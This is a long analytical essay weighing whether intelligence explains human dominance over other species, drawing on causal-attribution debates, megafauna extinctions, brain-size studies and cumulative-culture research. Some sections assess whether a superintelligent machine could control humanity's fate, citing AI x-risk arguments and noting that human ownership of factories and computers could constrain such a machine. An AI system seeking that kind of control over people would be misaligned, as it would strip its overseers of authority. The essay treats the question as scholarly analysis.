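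All of this can support either side. Even when genetic differences account for all of a trait's variation in a population (a heritability of 1.0), Lewontin points out that a simple environmental change could still alter the trait completely. This is why inborn errors of metabolism can be treated. Similarly, intelligence might explain very little of the past because it hardly varied, yet have large effects once machines make it vary more.

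However, this is hard to check because it depends on the spread being narrow. With a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly everyone has between about three quarters and one and a third times the typical intelligence. Data from such people could fit the multiplication formula perfectly and still be very little evidence that it holds for a mind with ten times the typical intelligence.

Asking what an increase would change therefore gets closer to the marginal claim, but the question must also specify which increase. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, imagines a farmer who uses three fertilizers and three breeds of plant in equal proportions. Average plant heights are 80, 50 and 20 units for the three fertilizers, and 55, 50 and 45 for the three breeds. Analysis of variance gives fertilizer a score of 5,400 and breed a score of 150, so fertilizer explains about 97 percent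 of the variation.

Suppose the farmer can afford only one of two changes. She can give the best fertilizer to 40 percent of her plants instead of a third, with the rest split equally between the other two fertilizers, or she can switch the entire field to the best breed. The fertilizer would add 3 units to the average height and the breed would add 5, so she should buy the breed, although it explains less than 3 percent of the variation. If she could instead afford the best fertilizer for half of her plants, with the other half again split equally, that would add 7.5 units and she should buy the fertilizer. Someone who says that more intelligence would change the world more than more energy or more laboratories has to make the same kind of comparison, which requires saying how much more of each she means and from what starting point.

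### The upstream argument

In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky argues that the power of guns and money belongs to intelligence because minds produced them. He mocks people who say that guns or money are more powerful than intelligence for talking as if guns had grown on trees. His argument assumes that whatever produces a thing deserves the credit for that thing's power.

He is correcting a real mistake, because asking whether intelligence or guns mattered more treats a cause and its own mechanism as competitors. In *Reading Interrogations #7. Causal Primacy*, Wright gives the example of a sociologist who finds that children's class background affects how far they get in education by changing what they aspire to. Wright says it makes no sense to ask whether background or aspirations mattered more, but it does make sense to compare background with the quality of the school, since both could work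 through aspirations. On this view, guns are not a rival to intelligence to the extent that intelligence works through them. But iron ore, factories and the tax revenue that pays for an army are rivals, because they work through guns too.

This rules out guns as a rival but doesn't credit their power to intelligence. To do that, Yudkowsky needs the rule that a producer deserves credit for the power of its products, and Northcott shows that this rule is not generally true. The historian A. H. M. Jones had used it to argue that barbarian invasions did more than internal decay to bring down Rome, because the invasions had partly caused the decay. Northcott answers that an earlier link in a causal chain need not be stronger than a later one. If removing either of two links would lower the probability of an event by 0.6, they are equally strong, whichever came first.

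His discussion of democratic reform suggests a better version of the upstream argument. Suppose a richer middle class comes to believe in political rights, and this belief leads to reform. In the short run, a change in belief would affect the chances of reform more than a change in wealth, which takes time to work. In the long run wealth matters more, because the belief would fade without something to sustain it. The same distinction applies to guns. An army that loses its rifles may lose next week's battle, but if its country can still design and make rifles, it may be fully armed again in a year. An army that still has its rifles, but whose country has lost that ability, can fight only until they wear out.

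Over long periods, then, the ability to produce weapons plausibly matters more than any particular stock of them. That ability depends on mines, machine tools and inherited knowledge as well as intelligence, so the argument still does not show how much intelligence contributes.

### The regress objection

The rule about producers also has no natural stopping point. If guns get their power from minds, then minds get theirs from natural selection, which built the brain, and from food, which fuels it. Gunsmiths could make guns full-time only because farmers grew more food than they ate, and their crops depended on the Sun. Anyone who applies the rule consistently will have to call the Sun, or perhaps the Big Bang, the most powerful force in history, and treat intelligence as an intermediate product, just as the rule treats guns.

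A defender can reply that sunlight reaches gorillas as well as humans, so it cannot explain why only humans have rifles, whereas a difference between their minds might. This is a good reason to stop at minds, but it replaces the upstream rule with one that credits whatever differs between the cases. Under that rule, surplus food is a serious candidate for explaining why one society had gunsmiths and another had none, because societies differ in how much they have. Neither surplus food nor skilled minds can simply be called upstream, because each is partly a product of the other. People invented farming, and the surplus food it produced helped more people develop skills.

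The defender might add that food and energy only set limits, and that minds choose what happens within them. Northcott adapts an example that Sober, Wright and Levine used to discuss this contrast. Imagine thirty possible government policies, five of them radical. Investors threaten to withdraw their money if the government tries a radical one, and a minister then picks one of the other twenty-five. The threat explains why the policy is not radical, and the minister's choice explains why it is this conventional policy instead of another. Neither is more important in general. Similarly, a designer's thinking may explain why an army has rifles instead of crossbows, but the food surplus could better explain why there is a weapons industry at all.

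The best reply to the regress is that, when we forecast what might transform the world next, it is reasonable to look at the factor that is about to change, however many other things were necessary to produce it. Several companies are trying to make machines much more intelligent, whereas nobody expects the Sun to become a thousand times brighter. I think this reply answers the regress for forecasting, but only by changing the question to what an increase in intelligence would do.

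### Whose minds were upstream?

Even if we credit the power of guns to intelligence, most of that intelligence belongs to people other than those who hold the guns. An officer who commands a thousand rifles almost certainly did not invent the rifle, and might not be able to explain how to make steel. He has the rifles because a state appointed him and his soldiers obey him. Tracing the power of the rifles back to intelligence therefore leads to thousands of inventors and craftsmen, most of them dead, and does not explain why this particular officer has that power.

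Lewontin gives an example of how tracing an outcome to a personal trait can mislead. A genetic difference in body chemistry may affect people's skin colour, and they may earn less because employers discriminate against people of that colour. In an analysis of variance, "economic success" would appear heritable. The genes do help cause the low income, but only because of how employers behave. An inventor's intelligence may likewise help cause an officer's power, but the officer would have none if his soldiers stopped obeying.

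A fair reply is that the historical claim is about humanity as a whole. If human minds produced the rifles and humans hold them, it doesn't matter that the inventor and the officer were different people when we compare humans with gorillas. But this reply treats intelligence as a property of a very large group over many generations, while the dominance claim is usually about a single machine or a group of copies.

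Defenders of the dominance claim can answer that the machine would not need to divide the work as humans do. The same system could design a weapon, plan its production and decide how to use it. This is the strongest reply, because the separation of inventors from rulers may be due to how little one person can learn and do in a lifetime.

But other people's control over an invention can also keep its inventor from ruling. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and presumably understood them better than any politician. The government kept the bombs, and in 1954 it took away his security clearance. A machine that designed a decisive weapon would start in a similar position if people owned the factory, the materials and the computers on which it ran.

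## The comparison between humans and other animals

Comparing whole species avoids the question of who invented the rifle and who holds it, because chimpanzees have no rifles. Their survival depends largely on what people do about forests and hunting. Applied to species, the argument from human history to machines is that humans control the fate of other species because humans are more intelligent, so a mind that exceeded human intelligence by a similar margin would control the fate of humans.

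### What humans control

The oldest evidence of human power over other species is the disappearance of the largest ones. According to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024), only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more survived to AD 1000. Those that died out included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial.

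Most of the losses in Australia and New Guinea came between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. In the Americas they began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago and continued until perhaps 5,000 years ago. Madagascar lost its largest animals about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago.

Svenning and colleagues argue that people were the main cause, because the order of the extinctions follows the spread of *Homo sapiens*. Where no earlier human relative had lived, losses were severe, and all the well-dated extinctions happened around or after the time people arrived. Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had lived beside human ancestors for longest, lost fewer. Ice ages had come and gone for about a million years, some of them harsher than the last, without killing large animals disproportionately, which counts against the main rival explanation, a changing climate. Elephants and their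 relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they vanished from both.

*Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) came to the opposite conclusion for North America. It found that between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, large animals became scarcer when the temperature fell, but their numbers had no detectable relation to the number of people. Like earlier studies, it used radiocarbon dates as a rough census, in which more dated bones suggest more animals and more dated hearths suggest more people. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) had compared such counts and linked three cases of extinction to hunting and five to climate. Stewart and colleagues reanalysed the same data because every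 radiocarbon date is uncertain, and simply adding the dates up can make that uncertainty look like a rise or fall in numbers. Their model draws many possible sequences of dates and fits each one separately.

Pelton and colleagues objected that no accurate measure of either population exists for those years, and Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) replied. Even if the result stands, the analysis tested only whether animals declined as human numbers grew. A small, steady population of hunters could exterminate an animal that breeds as slowly as a mammoth without producing that correlation. The end of an ice age also cannot explain the losses in New Zealand 600 years ago. People probably caused most of the losses worldwide, but how much they contributed in North America is still unresolved.

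Hard evidence of hunting is also missing in Australia. In 1967 Michael Archer and his colleagues noticed a cut in the shinbone of an extinct kangaroo, and later interpreted it as a butchery mark. Archer, Akerman and colleagues (2025), in *Australia's First Peoples*, withdrew that interpretation after scanning the bone. A small crack inside the cut stops at both ends where it meets older cracks that formed as the bone dried out. Somebody therefore cut the bone long after the animal died, and probably after it had fossilized. Archer and colleagues now think Australia's First Peoples were collecting fossils. This removes a piece of evidence for hunting but doesn't change the dates.

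Extermination is also a poor example of control if nobody intended it. The recent recovery of wolves and bison in Europe is a better one. Since the 1960s the number of wolves there has grown more than eighteenfold and the number of European bison more than a hundredfold, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater human tolerance. People chose this outcome and could reverse it.

People have much less control over small creatures. The extinctions that wiped out the mammoths hardly affected mammals under 10 kilograms. Mosquitoes still spread malaria, which kills more than half a million people a year, although governments have fought both for over a century. Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, and bacteria, which have no brains, keep evolving resistance to drugs. Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts makes a similar point about other animals in *Counterarguments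 to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" means existential risk). Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, she writes, but "they do not rule gnats" and have no obviously greater control over the environment.

Humans control the fate of large animals that breed slowly, but only some other species. This limit is less reassuring for humans because they too are large and breed slowly. A person takes nearly twenty years to grow up, while a mosquito takes a week or two. If a machine's relationship to people ever resembled people's relationship to other species, people would be more like mammoths than mosquitoes. But there are some eight billion people, and unlike mammoths they can discuss the danger and prepare for it.

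### Whether intelligence explains it

If intelligence is the reason for human control, we might expect more intelligent animals to have more control. Nobody has a good intelligence test for all species, so biologists often use brain size, which is a poor substitute. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, although it is smaller in proportion to the body. Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, may have had larger brains than modern people, as Yudkowsky points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

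Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains work. If making a brain four times larger had been enough, he argues, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, because the size of an organ can change quickly when selection favours it. But he thinks the brain's growth still shows that extra thinking was worth the energy it required. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let an animal do the same thinking with less brain tissue, and further thinking was of little use to it, its descendants should evolve smaller brains and use the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. The brains of human ancestors grew instead.

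This is a good argument that intelligence helped our ancestors leave more surviving offspring. But a peacock's tail does the same for peacocks without giving them control of anything. Yudkowsky also infers from the Neanderthals that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent human evolution. Most of the growth in human power has therefore come since brains stopped growing.

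Better evidence about brains comes from animals that people have moved around the world. In 2005 biologists compared 645 attempts to introduce birds of 195 species to new places. Species with larger brains for their size were more likely to establish themselves, even after allowing for the effort people had put into each introduction and for the tendency of related species and neighbouring regions to have similar results. These species were also more inventive, for example in finding new ways to feed, so the larger brains probably helped by making behaviour more flexible. *Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) found the same pattern among introduced amphibians and reptiles in six of seven regions, with Australasia as the exception.

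The pattern does not hold everywhere. Among parrots introduced to the United States, *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* reports no effect of brain size (p = 0.341), and the only factor that mattered was how long ago a species had arrived. However, the model was cursory and left out the number of birds released and the local temperature. Birds that reached oceanic islands without human help are a more serious exception. They have larger brains than related birds on continents, but *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* finds that their ancestors did not, and that the difference mostly evolved after the birds arrived. Crows and parrots were common colonists, but so were pigeons and rails, which have small brains.

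Together, the studies make it likely that intelligence helps animals survive in unfamiliar places. But survival is much less than control. No introduced bird controls its new home, and these birds were there only because people brought them.

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* applies the same test to chimpanzees. They are more intelligent than lions and leopards but dominate neither, and both kill chimpanzees fairly often. The writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no general rule that the most intelligent animal in an area controls the others. A commenter suggests one reason, that most conflicts between animals are not fights to the finish. Such conflicts can resemble the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly cannot turn the wheel will beat a cleverer opponent, whose best choice is then to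 swerve.

The post concludes that a qualitative divide separates humans from other animals. Intelligence could still be the cause, since a trait can have little effect up to a certain level and a large effect beyond it. Another commenter proposes that humans reached that level when they could make better weapons than other animals have. Below it, a large brain might have more drawbacks than benefits. But then the argument depends on where the divides are, which we can't learn from ranking animals by intelligence.

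### The timing objection

David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, objects that humans became powerful far too late for their brains to explain it. In a passage from his book *Better without AI*, which a commenter quotes under the same post, he writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says that technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and he attributes them to cultural evolution. He adds that the Industrial Revolution was almost certainly not due to any increase in innate intelligence. Another commenter dates *Homo sapiens* to about 200,000 years ago and farming to about 12,000, which would mean that people lived without farms for 94 percent of their existence.

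Chapman is right about the Industrial Revolution, but he puts the start of human power too late. People had crossed open sea to reach Australia by about 65,000 years ago and were hunting mammoths in northern Siberia 45,000 years ago. Chimpanzees have never spread beyond tropical Africa. If people also caused most of the extinctions in Australia, they had transformed a continent tens of thousands of years before farming began.

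This reply corrects Chapman's dates but doesn't refute his explanation. People needed warm clothing to survive a Siberian winter, and weapons and companions to kill a mammoth. They learned from one another how to make the clothing and weapons. Svenning and colleagues note that earlier human relatives were also capable hunters of large animals, yet only modern humans caused severe extinctions on a wide scale. They suggest that growing populations and changes in culture explain the difference.

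Chapman's objection also assumes that a cause which was present all along should have had visible effects all along, which is not true of anything that compounds. Suppose that brains of constant quality increased the stock of useful techniques by 0.005 percent a year, too little for anyone alive to notice. The stock would double about every 14,000 years and grow roughly 150-fold in 100,000 years. Half of the final stock would have appeared in the last 14,000 years, although the brains and the growth rate never changed. Unchanged brains could therefore explain why the stock grew at all, but not why its growth rate later rose.

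### Whether it could happen again

The argument's last step assumes that a machine could exceed humans "by a similar margin", but there is no unit for measuring that margin. Human brains are three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but that ratio means little for software. Grace adds that humans surpass chimpanzees as a society with accumulated discoveries, whereas people usually imagine a machine surpassing one person. She thinks that human-level intelligence without a society achieves almost nothing, perhaps "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". The Manhattan Project employed about a hundred thousand people for several years, so she estimates that anyone who expects better weapons from a machine somewhat more intelligent than one person is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

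Grace's objection is strong when applied to a single machine slightly above the human level, but weaker when applied to many machines or to one far above that level. She also expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

A second difficulty is that the evidence consists of one case. Only humans build cities and decide the fate of large animals, and they differ from chimpanzees in language, cooperation, hands and the habit of copying others as well as in intelligence. If there were many intelligent species, we could check whether those with clumsy hands also succeeded, but with only one, we can't tell from the outcome which difference was responsible. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suspects that ants, which cooperate very well, might have become dominant with bigger brains.

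Vinding accepts that humans gained an enormous advantage over chimpanzees, but argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that nothing could gain the same advantage over humans. He identifies two "zero-to-one" steps. One is symbolic language, which allows people to represent complex ideas and develop them together. The other is technology that improves on what earlier generations made. Many animals use sticks and stones, but only humans have technology of this kind.

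Vinding argues that such a step can happen only once. Astronomers already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent successor could improve the predictions only slightly. Biologists already know that species evolve by natural selection, so nobody can make that discovery again. Before technology, humans used only the energy they digested. They now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and a future civilization could harvest more, but it could not repeat the step from harvesting none.

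Vinding also dates these changes much later than the split between humans and chimpanzees. Early humans presumably had the potential to learn physics, but there was no physics yet for anyone to teach them. He therefore attributes the human advantage to what happened "between and around brains". On this account, a better brain in a machine would not have comparable effects on its own.

He uses the same reasoning to reject the idea that future machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to animals. He quotes Hanson, who thinks that goldfish cannot understand humans because they have no capacity for abstract thought, and Naam, who points out that physics already limits what a computer the size of a solar system could do. This is a sound reply to the claim that such machines would be beyond all understanding, but it does not show that people could resist them, since a chess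 player can know exactly how a program works and still lose to it every time.

The argument also relies too heavily on the term "zero-to-one". A first step can happen only once, but we can't infer the size of the next step from that. Yudkowsky remarks that every gain is a one-time gain in this sense, since "you cannot invent the steam engine twice", yet people have kept inventing things.

### Yudkowsky's division of the credit

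Yudkowsky had considered a similar argument in 2013, and he took it more seriously than his 2007 essay might suggest. Individual humans are more intelligent than individual chimpanzees, but humans are also far more numerous and communicate much better. He compares dividing the credit among these advantages to explaining why an investment portfolio returned 20 percent. The more of the return came from stocks, the less can have come from bonds. In the same way, the more credit for nuclear weapons we give to writing or large populations, the less is left for better brains.

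He then considers arguments on both sides. An obvious reply is that the causes depend on each other, since chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years even if engineers could transfer skills directly from one to another. But if the large gains came from starting to share knowledge, a more intelligent machine could not make those gains again, because humans have already started. He responds that humans may have barely started. People pass on their skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas machines might copy whole skills from one to another.

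Yudkowsky's next reply is that the first bit of sharing might matter most. He gives some figures without a formula, but a simple one fits them. If *N* thinkers can each pass on a share *c* of their work, the most that any of them can build on, measured in lifetimes of thinking, is

accumulated thinking = 1 + *c* × (*N* − 1)

| Thinkers | Share passed on | Accumulated thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 lifetime |
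| 1,000 | 1% | about 11 lifetimes |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 lifetimes |
| 100 million | 1% | about 1 million lifetimes |

A thousand thinkers who share a little can outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but even if the thousand shared everything, they would be no match for a hundred million who share a little. For the larger group, going from no sharing to 1 percent multiplies the total by a million, while going from 1 percent to 100 percent multiplies it by only another hundred. If the world works like this, humans have already gained most of the advantage of sharing.

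The same formula can also favour machines. A million copies of a program that shared everything would equal the hundred million people who share 1 percent, even if each copy thought no better or faster than one person. Whether better sharing brings a small or decisive gain therefore depends on how many copies somebody can afford to run, which we cannot learn from the comparison with chimpanzees.

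Yudkowsky offers the printing press as evidence that later improvements in sharing knowledge can still matter greatly. He asks why printing and the Industrial Revolution brought larger gains than speech or writing if the only important threshold was between sharing and not sharing. The question is a good one, but the centuries after Gutenberg also brought coal, ocean trade and new institutions, so printing cannot account for all the gains.

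Yudkowsky gives less weight to another supposed threshold, the ability to understand anything that can be understood. The novelist Greg Egan imagined a theorem to this effect in *Schild's Ladder* (2002), which has no superintelligences because human-level minds can already think about everything. Yudkowsky replies that some people never manage to understand linear algebra. If such a person were immortal, they could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape and still not understand linear algebra. He concedes that human abstraction seems sufficient to grasp every future technology we can now imagine, though we would not have imagined any that are beyond us.

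He thinks humans have probably crossed important thresholds, but he doubts that "such a young species as ours" is already 99 percent of the way over one, rather than 10 percent or 0.03 percent. He is extremely sceptical that all the big thresholds are in the past. Future ones might include being able to expand onto new hardware and to rewrite one's own source code. Gloor suggests a threshold of the same kind, a point beyond which each improvement helps produce the next.

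This is a good reason not to assume, as Vinding does, that the human advantage was the last of its kind. It is not evidence that another is near, because the percentages are guesses and Yudkowsky admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* takes the more defensible position that another divide is possible, but that nobody has given a reason to be 90 percent confident of it.

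A machine might not need a new kind of ability, however. One commenter under the post argues that a species either accumulates culture or does not, so machines could differ from humans only in speed. Another imagines waking for one day each month while everyone else lives normally, and expects to be completely overwhelmed after a few such days. The others would be no more intelligent, but would have about thirty times as long to think. The commenter adds that the analogy holds only if the world is full of fast machines, since one person awake among billions of sleepers would get far less done.

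## Accumulated culture as the rival explanation

Chapman and Vinding both attribute human power to *cumulative culture*, meaning knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations until they exceed what any one person could invent. If they are right, individual intelligence contributed less to human success than Yudkowsky suggests in his essay. Researchers have looked for evidence in the fate of lost explorers, in the number of fishing tools on Pacific islands and in a wheel that students rolled down a track.

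### Reasoning or copying

In *The Cognitive Niche*, Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) describes an arms race between animals and the things they eat, as Yudkowsky does. He argues that humans can devise a trap or a weapon within a lifetime because they reason about cause and effect, while their prey can respond only by evolving. He also counts cooperation and language among the human advantages.

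He gives the example of an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, which the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described. The hunters recognized an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They filled it with smoke from old termite nests and sealed the other exits where the smoke came out. They dug several holes but missed the animal. One man then tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot with their ears to the ground. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once.

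Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, reply that "none of us is nearly smart enough" to work out how to live in even one habitat. They ask the reader to imagine being alone in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average −25 °C to −35 °C. The Inuit there wore parkas of caribou skin taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They had no trees, so they burned seal fat in stone lamps and made short bows from driftwood, strengthened with a web of sinew. Boyd and colleagues doubt that any newcomer could invent all this before freezing to death.

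The two sides disagree less than this contrast suggests. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning and causal reasoning. Pinker holds that know-how, language and cooperation each make the other two more valuable, and he grants that the armadillo hunters inherited some of their tricks from earlier generations. He also cites data showing that men in foraging societies eat more than they produce until they are 18, and that their output peaks at 32. He takes this as a sign that hunting depends on knowledge, but it supports Boyd and colleagues' view just as well, since each hunter could hardly work out alone a skill that takes so long to learn.

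Pinker and Boyd and colleagues disagree about where good techniques come from. Pinker thinks somebody works out why a technique succeeds and then shares that understanding with others. Boyd and colleagues think a technique can become very good even if nobody who has ever used it understood why it works.

### How copying can improve a technique nobody understands

Bitter manioc, a root that feeds many people in the tropics, contains cyanide. Pinker counts removing poison from plants among the achievements of reasoning, while Henrich uses manioc as evidence against that view. In the Colombian Amazon, women scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove most of the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. But small amounts of cyanide do serious harm over years, and according to *The human life history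 is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, these amounts are too small to taste. A cook therefore can't tell from any single meal whether the food is safe.

People can still arrive at the solution by copying. Suppose that one household in ten leaves its pulp to stand for two days, perhaps because someone once forgot about it. These households eat less cyanide, so 60 percent of them look healthy, compared with 40 percent of the rest. Young women don't know why some households are healthier, but each learns to cook from one that looks healthy. Out of 100 households, 6 that wait look healthy and so do 36 that don't. The share that waits will therefore rise from 10 percent to 6 in 42, or about 14 percent, in the next generation.

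The ratio of households that wait to households that don't grows by half every generation, and after ten generations about 87 percent of households wait. If some of the cooks also sing over the pot, the young women will copy the singing just as faithfully. Because singing has no effect on health, it will on average become neither more nor less common. The young women only have to recognize who is doing well, without separating the useful step from the useless one.

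A clever cook who trusts her own judgement may notice that boiled manioc no longer tastes bitter, skip the remaining processing steps to save hours of work, and slowly poison her family. Portuguese traders brought manioc to Africa without the Amazonian processing methods, and centuries later chronic cyanide poisoning was still a health problem there. African farmers were as intelligent as Amazonian ones, but had not inherited the technique.

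Copying does not always help a population, however. Suppose a good technique is worth 10 units of food and working it out takes effort worth 3, so people who think for themselves gain 7. The first copiers gain nearly 10, because they copy people who have just worked the technique out. As copying spreads, more people copy other copiers, and because the environment keeps changing, more of them end up with outdated techniques. Copying stops spreading once copiers also gain only 7, which leaves everybody as well off as before anyone copied. Boyd and colleagues use this result to argue against the idea that culture merely spreads the effort behind clever people's inventions across many people. In their view, copying raises the average gain only if it also helps a population produce better techniques, as it does when people choose their teachers well or when each generation starts from a good bow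 instead of from nothing. Very small random changes to a bow improve it about half the time, whereas large ones usually ruin it.

Henrich's manioc example doesn't show that nobody ever reasoned about how to process the plant. The first people to process it left no record of what they thought, and a user who cannot explain a step may have inherited it from someone who could. Where records exist, they show a mixture of reasoning and accident. In 1824 an Inuit hunter in Greenland, Jens Reimer, wanted to fire a gun from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he put down the paddle. He tried trailing a line behind it, which failed, and then fastened a half-submerged board to the stern like a ship's rudder, which didn't work well either. Younger hunters copied him with even cruder rudders, which they hid under the waterline out of embarrassment, and there the rudders turned out to work. Reimer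 reasoned about the problem, but the solution came from the younger hunters' accident and fifty years of small improvements.

### Lost explorers and lost tools

Boyd and colleagues' best-known evidence comes from Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet Inuit had been raising children in the region for at least 700 years, as Boyd writes in *Culture*, a post for the Leakey Foundation. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He learned from the local Netsilik people how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle sled dogs, and his crew survived.

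The sailors were presumably as innately intelligent as the Inuit, so the two groups differed largely in what they knew. But the comparison with Amundsen is imperfect, because he had only six companions. Boyd and colleagues call the island "rich in animal resources" but describe the surrounding region as harsh and unproductive even for the Arctic. Since the Inuit lived in small groups, 129 expert hunters in one place might have starved too. Amundsen's success also depended on his ability to learn Inuit skills within two winters, which no other animal could have done.

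The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better case. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors were intelligent and remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears, but they did not know how to make them and could not reinvent them over the next forty years. Without these tools, they could no longer hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful fish in nearby streams. Around 1862 a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their shrinking population began to grow, so it is hard to argue that they had simply stopped needing the tools.

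### Does a larger population keep better tools?

Tasmania may have lost its tools in the same way on a larger scale. Rising seas cut it off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 inhabitants used about two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than people on the mainland, and archaeologists have found that their ancestors once made bone tools and ate fish. Henrich offered an explanation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most copies are worse than the original, but in a large enough population someone will usually surpass it by luck or insight, and the next generation copies that person. The average skill changes in each generation by

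change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln *N*)

- α is how far a typical copier falls short of the best person.
- β is how much the copies vary.
- *N* is the number of learners.

The skill improves only if *N* is large enough to make the result positive. Suppose α is 7 times β for a simple skill and 9 times β for a complicated one. The simple skill then needs about 620 learners and the complicated one about 4,550. An island of 4,000 people would keep the simple skill and gradually lose the complicated one.

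*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), by Krist Vaesen and colleagues, argues that population size matters in this model only under implausible conditions, such as everyone being able to find and copy the best craftsman. If children mostly learn from their parents, as they do in many foraging societies, more people elsewhere on the island make little difference. The paper also argues that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence contradicts the model's predictions. The Inuit, for example, lived in small groups but had some of the most elaborate equipment of any foragers. Perhaps people make complicated tools where a failed hunt means death. If so, Tasmanians may have had simple tools because they could live well enough with them.

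Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd partly avoided this difficulty by comparing islands with similar environments. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), they counted the kinds of tool that ten island societies used to gather food from the sea. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds; Tonga, with 17,500, had 55; and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Across all ten, a population ten times larger went with nearly twice as many kinds of tool. There were exceptions. The Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had only 19 kinds, while Yap, with fewer than 5,000, had 43. Contact with other islands does not obviously explain that gap, since both had more of it than some of the other societies did.

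Ten islands are a small sample, though the pattern remains if we leave out Hawaii. A more serious problem is that the pattern does not favour copying over reasoning as an explanation. If one person in a thousand is clever enough to invent a new fish trap, an island with more people will also have more inventors.

In Henrich's own formula, intelligence also matters more than his argument about Tasmania might suggest. If better learners halved the typical shortfall for the complicated skill, from 9 times β to 4.5 times, the population needed to maintain it would fall from about 4,550 to 51.

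### The wheel experiments

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a technique could improve without anyone understanding it. They gave French university students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. A wheel turns more easily if the weights are near the hub, and an uneven arrangement can give it a better start. Each student had five attempts, then passed their last two arrangements and the resulting speeds to the next student in a chain of five.

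Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. After their attempts, the students answered ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels did not improve any faster. A student who inherited a theory about the hub, for example, learned more about the hub but less about how uneven weights help at the start.

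François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed. Each question had a third option, "no difference", which was always wrong. Their paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, explains that students who expected all three answers to be correct equally often would have lost about a third of the marks for that reason alone. When they repeated the experiment with longer tests and without this option, understanding rose along with speed.

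Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) reported a third version, with 90 participants in Gothenburg, in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They graded each participant's written theory from 0 to 4, and grades rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations. Participants in the fifth generation wrote worse theories, probably because they knew nobody would inherit them. Participants with better theories built faster wheels, but scores on the original kind of test were unrelated to theory grades or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

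In all three experiments the wheels became faster along the chain, but the finding that understanding stayed the same did not hold when the test changed. People may still be able to improve a technique without understanding it, but the wheel experiments are now weak evidence that they normally do. The wheel is also a much easier problem than a bow. Even the students in Lille already had useful intuitions about what would make a wheel roll, and did not move the weights at random.

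Seeing other people's work does not guarantee improvement, either. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* describes chains of children aged four and a half to six who tried to build tall towers. Each child saw the previous two children's finished towers, yet the chains did no better than children who saw no towers. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* offers a sensible explanation of such results, arguing that learning is rarely purely social or purely individual, and that trial and error works best where a society organizes it, for example through apprenticeships.

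### The collective brain

Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna describe a society as a "collective brain". *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016) argues that inventions mostly come from luck, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas, and that a society produces more of them when it connects more people who copy accurately and differ from one another. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* reports evidence from Henrich that innovation rose in Britain after 1840, when anyone could post a letter for a penny, and fell in the United States when Prohibition closed the saloons where people had exchanged ideas. The saloon example is more persuasive, because Britain was also building railways in the 1840s, which could have contributed to the rise.

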